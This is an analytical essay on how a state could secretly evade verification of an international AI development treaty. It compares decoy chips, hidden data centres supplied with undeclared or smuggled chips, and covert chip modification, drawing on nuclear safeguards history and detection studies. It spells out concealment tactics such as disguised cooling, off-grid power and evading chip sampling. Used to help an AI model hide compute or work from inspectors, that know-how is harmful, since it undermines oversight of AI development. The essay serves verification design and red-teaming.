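Hiding compute is attractive because it is simple. A state that never declares 10,000 of its accelerators needs no decoys, copied keys or trojans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. The chips look much like other computers, and 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. The state could train one model across several such clusters.

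A hidden site needs a building, cooling, network equipment and staff as well as chips, and any of these could reveal it. A declared data centre already has them, and inspectors expect it to use tens of megawatts. If a state modifies its declared chips, it can do forbidden work in a building that inspectors visit regularly. Modifying chips becomes more attractive as inspectors get better at finding hidden sites.

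A state that replaces declared chips with decoys also has to hide the genuine chips at another site. Inspectors could detect the decoys or find the hidden site. A state that already had enough undeclared chips would have little reason to take on both risks.

### What nuclear cheats did

Nuclear inspectors also have to divide their efforts between declared material and secret sites. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviews how states behaved under these agreements up to early 2023. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons by building secret facilities, which the standard safeguards failed to reveal. The review found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded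 facility.

Iraq and Yugoslavia both planned to divert nuclear material that was under safeguards. Iraq intended to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor after it invaded Kuwait, but dropped the plan when coalition bombing accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed. Yugoslavia cancelled its weapons programme before diverting any material. In North Korea, early inspections showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it first declared. A state joining an AI treaty could similarly under-declare chips made before the treaty was signed.

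The record has become less clear since the review. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites that had been under safeguards, and inspectors could then no longer confirm that all of Iran's several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium was where Iran had declared it. This does not show that Iran diverted any.

States that cheated on nuclear agreements may have avoided diversion because the safeguards against it were strong, so the nuclear record may not show that a state cheating on an AI treaty would prefer hidden compute. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. A government that believed this would have good reason to build a secret facility instead, especially when inspectors had little power to look for one. Since the late 1990s, many states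 have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The review reports no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material under one, although inspectors detected some undeclared nuclear activities in Iran. The protocols may have deterred cheating, or states that planned to cheat may have avoided signing them.

Undetected cheating leaves no public record. According to the review, it is unlikely that many weapons programmes have stayed secret, partly because a state usually wants its rivals to know that it has a deterrent. That reason applies less to AI, because a state could benefit from a forbidden model for years without announcing it.

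The analogy has other weaknesses:

- **Time.** Other states discovered the secret nuclear programmes in the review, or the governments abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. A forbidden training run might take only a month, so inspectors could find the site too late.
- **Traces.** Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect some distance away. The review knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.
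- **Supply.** Advanced chips come from far fewer places than uranium, which should make undeclared chips harder to obtain.
- **Modification.** A state can leave a modified chip in place and let inspectors count it. Nuclear material offers no close equivalent, so the record gives little indication of how often states would try this.

The Supermicro allegations suggest a preference for substitution, unlike the nuclear cases, since the defendants are accused of using decoys. The checks they faced were much weaker than nuclear safeguards, and cheats in both settings may have chosen whichever method inspectors were least likely to notice.

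### Three routes to 10,000 secret accelerators

Suppose a state makes its own chips, declares 100,000 accelerators, and wants 10,000 accelerators' worth of secret computing. It could replace a tenth of its declared chips with decoys, supply a hidden site with chips it makes but doesn't declare, or modify every declared chip to hide a tenth of its work. The table compares these options. The lead times for decoys and hidden sites are rough guesses.

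| | Decoys for 10,000 declared chips | Hidden site with undeclared chips | Modification in all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 decoys, no extra accelerators | 10,000 extra accelerators | No extra accelerators |
| Capacity left for declared work | 90,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators | 90,000 accelerators |
| Power | 10–15 megawatts at a secret site | 10–15 megawatts at a secret site | No new supply, but the hidden work uses energy at declared sites |
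| People who might know | Data-centre technicians, drivers, staff at the secret site | Factory record-keepers, packaging workers, staff at the secret site | Some chip designers, and operators who run the hidden work |
| Lead time | Months for the decoys, one or two years for the site | One or two years | Several years |
| Where inspectors could detect it | Random chip checks, cameras, shipments, the secret site, whistleblowers | Production counts, suppliers, construction, the secret site, whistleblowers | Design review, imaging, outside monitoring, whistleblowers |

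The power figures assume chips similar to the H100. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 draw about 150 megawatts, or 15 megawatts per 10,000, including servers and network equipment.

Decoys are the easiest to detect if inspectors can test the chips properly. About 30 perfect checks of randomly chosen chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 decoys. If inspectors made 300 checks, a state could use only about 230 decoys and still have an even chance of avoiding detection.

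Checking declared chips cannot reveal a separate stock of undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to find the site where the undeclared chips are kept or notice the extra production, which might be a tiny share of a fab's ordinary output.

A hidden site would also need technicians close by. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a site with 10,000 accelerators would have nearly five interruptions a day. Not every interruption requires a repair, but someone would often have to replace a part or reconnect a cable.

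If the state modifies every chip, its success depends on whether any test can detect the modification, not on how many chips inspectors check. Outside monitoring might still expose the hidden work, since that work would use about a tenth as much energy as the declared sites use for computing. But in the study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, power measurements could rule out hidden work of that size only under tight restrictions on the state.

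Modifying every chip also takes the longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance features, and another four years to deploy them widely. A state could design its modification at the same time, but it would have to wait for the new chips to replace the old ones. Discovery would also be worse for the state. It might lose 10,000 accelerators if inspectors found a hidden site, but a trojan in every chip would give them reason to distrust all 100,000.

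Some made-up odds can help compare the chances of escape. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden site escapes detection, a 50% chance that undeclared production goes unnoticed, and a 50% chance that no test can detect the modification, all independent of each other.

| Route | What has to succeed | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 30 perfect checks miss every decoy (4%), and the site stays hidden (50%) | About 2% |
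| Undeclared production | Nobody notices the production (50%), and the site stays hidden (50%) | 25% |
| Universal modification | No test can see it (50%) | 50% |

The ranking of the last two could easily change, because nobody knows the real odds. If outside monitoring had a 60% chance of exposing the hidden work, for example, the universal modification would have only a 20% chance of escaping. The case against decoys is more robust, because they need a hidden site just as undeclared chips do, so they make sense only if fooling the chip inspectors is easier than obtaining 10,000 undeclared chips.

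### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellites can find most large data centres that nobody has tried to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a classifier for satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The four data centres it missed used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This is one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared site. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit in about 2,000 square metres, but it would normally need cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A state could therefore disguise the site by putting it in one corner of a large factory, where cooling equipment would stand out less.

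Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state was trying to hide them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records have similar limits. AI data centres tend to draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use.

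The number of false alarms depends on how small a site inspectors are looking for. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate data centres would produce at most about 13 false alarms above 10 megawatts and up to 300 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also have to rule out other buildings with similar power use.

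The inspected state may control the electricity company and its records, or it may avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that US naval reactors can each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Adapting one to power a data centre would be a large project, but the data centre would then not draw grid power that a utility could report.

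Hiding the site underwater would solve the cooling problem but make repairs much harder. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or ones disguised as industrial buildings. They find that a site on the seabed would be most visible to satellites during construction and maintenance. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the necessary power cable, and inspectors could try to track them. Once the site was running, heat sensors would probably miss it unless the water was shallow and calm.

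Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also use information from suppliers to look for hidden sites, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Social media posts and news reports might reveal construction work. Baker and colleagues expect all of these methods to work poorly against a well-hidden site that keeps its activities secret.

In the nuclear cases, the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them it learned about the sites mainly from intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar tips, and it would need the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice.

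### Where the undeclared chips could come from

A state could secretly stockpile chips before signing the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, leaving 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of these too, but around a million might remain unaccounted for.

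Most of those million chips may be in ordinary use at small companies, but a secret stock of 10,000 would be only 1% of them. Inspectors can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large data centres.

Smuggling could add to the stock. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the Supermicro scheme diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Fortune reports that the servers contained Nvidia H200s and B200s. If each accelerator cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the alleged shipments would amount to about 13,000 accelerators, moved by private smugglers in about three weeks.

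The case is a poor basis for estimating smuggling as a whole. The defendants are presumed innocent, the price per accelerator is only illustrative, and prosecutors can count only the schemes they discover. The Chinese government might know where the servers are and declare them under a treaty, but if it left them out, inspectors at declared sites would not see them.

New undeclared chips should be harder to obtain, because so few facilities make leading ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that tracking critical equipment would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. One example of such equipment is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on leading chips and is made only by ASML.

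*How to Catch a GPU* says that covert fabs cannot currently make frontier AI chips, because the fabs needed are too large and complex to hide. It adds that even a fab for less advanced chips would be easier to find than the data centres using its chips.

Tracking EUV machines alone would not be enough, since SMIC makes Huawei's accelerators without them. Inspectors would also have to track older lithography machines, which are more common. A state also does not need a secret fab if it can make extra chips at a declared one. The evidence against secret fabs is therefore stronger than the evidence against undeclared production in general.

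### How the agreement and the state change the answer

The size of the forbidden activity matters most. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a secret cluster would take to reach three of these limits, assuming each accelerator performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
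|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a state could break it in a month with 1,000 accelerators. A site of that size would use about 1 megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Inspectors could still find 1,000 decoys among 100,000 declared chips with about 300 perfect checks. A low limit therefore makes hidden sites much harder to find, but only increases the number of chip checks needed to find decoys. A low limit also helps a state that modifies every chip, because each chip would have to conceal only 1% of its work.

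If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, the state would need about 100,000 secret accelerators to finish a run within a year. A single site holding them would use 100 to 200 megawatts and be difficult to hide. The state might do better to modify a declared stock of a million accelerators and conceal a tenth of their work. Or it could divide the secret accelerators among 20 sites of 5,000 each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects improvements in distributed training to make this feasible, and argues that a government might accept 30% higher costs.

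The amount of computing that matters may also fall over time. The same paper cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 accelerators today might take about 1,100 in two years. An agreement that began with a high limit might have to lower it, and hidden sites would become a bigger problem.

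A state's ability to make chips determines which routes are open to it. A state that buys all its accelerators abroad cannot modify them during manufacture or produce undeclared chips itself, so its main options are decoys, smuggled chips and any stock it already has. A state with its own fabs could try all three routes in the example. If inspectors counted its wafers and finished chips closely, it would have more reason to modify the chips they were counting.

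Chips made before the agreement matter most in the first few years. A state that already has 10,000 undeclared accelerators does not need to fool anyone at a fab or a declared data centre. This advantage should shrink as the chips wear out and become less efficient than new ones, but it could shrink slowly. If a third of the hidden chips failed each year, about 4,400 would remain after two years. That would be four times the 1,100 needed for the same model if the efficiency estimate held.

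This suggests that hidden compute is the more likely choice soon after an agreement begins, especially if the first declarations are incomplete and the limit is low. Covert modification becomes a more plausible alternative later, if the state designs its own chips and inspectors have become good at counting production and finding secret sites. Decoys are likely only where checks are weak.

### Giving each route the same budget and deadline

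Most of this comparison depends on guesses about how well a determined government would carry out each route. Red-team exercises could replace some of these guesses with evidence. Separate teams would attempt each route with the same budget and deadline, while inspectors with their own fixed budget tried to catch them without knowing which routes were in use.

The organisers could not give each team 10,000 real accelerators. Scaling everything down would be misleading, because a hundred accelerators would fit in a shipping container and be unrealistically easy to hide. The organisers could install a few hundred accelerators at an industrial site and use electric heaters to bring its power use up to 10 megawatts. The hidden-site team would then have to conceal the building work, the cooling and its staff's daily movements.

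The decoy team could work in a real data centre, replacing a tenth of the chips with decoys and moving the genuine ones to a secret site. A fab could let the undeclared-production team falsify a copy of its records and remove some marked dies. The modification team would need test chips made with a covert change, and inspectors would have to search the chips and their design files.

The score should reflect how much computing each route would provide before inspectors discovered it. If the hidden site opened after 18 months with 10,000 accelerators and inspectors found it a year later, it would provide 120,000 accelerator-months of computing. If 10,000 modified chips entered service after five years and went undetected for three more, they would provide 360,000. If only the first two years counted, the hidden site would score 60,000 and the modified chips nothing. The organisers should therefore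 compare the routes over both a short and a long period, using simulation for the later years.

They should also run the exercise several times. After seeing the results of each round, the inspectors could move money between chip checks, production counts and searches for hidden sites, and the cheating side could choose a new route. If the cheating side always switched to whatever the inspectors had neglected, no single route would be the most likely under every inspection plan. The inspectors could then look for the budget split that left the cheating side with the least secret computing power, whichever route it chose.
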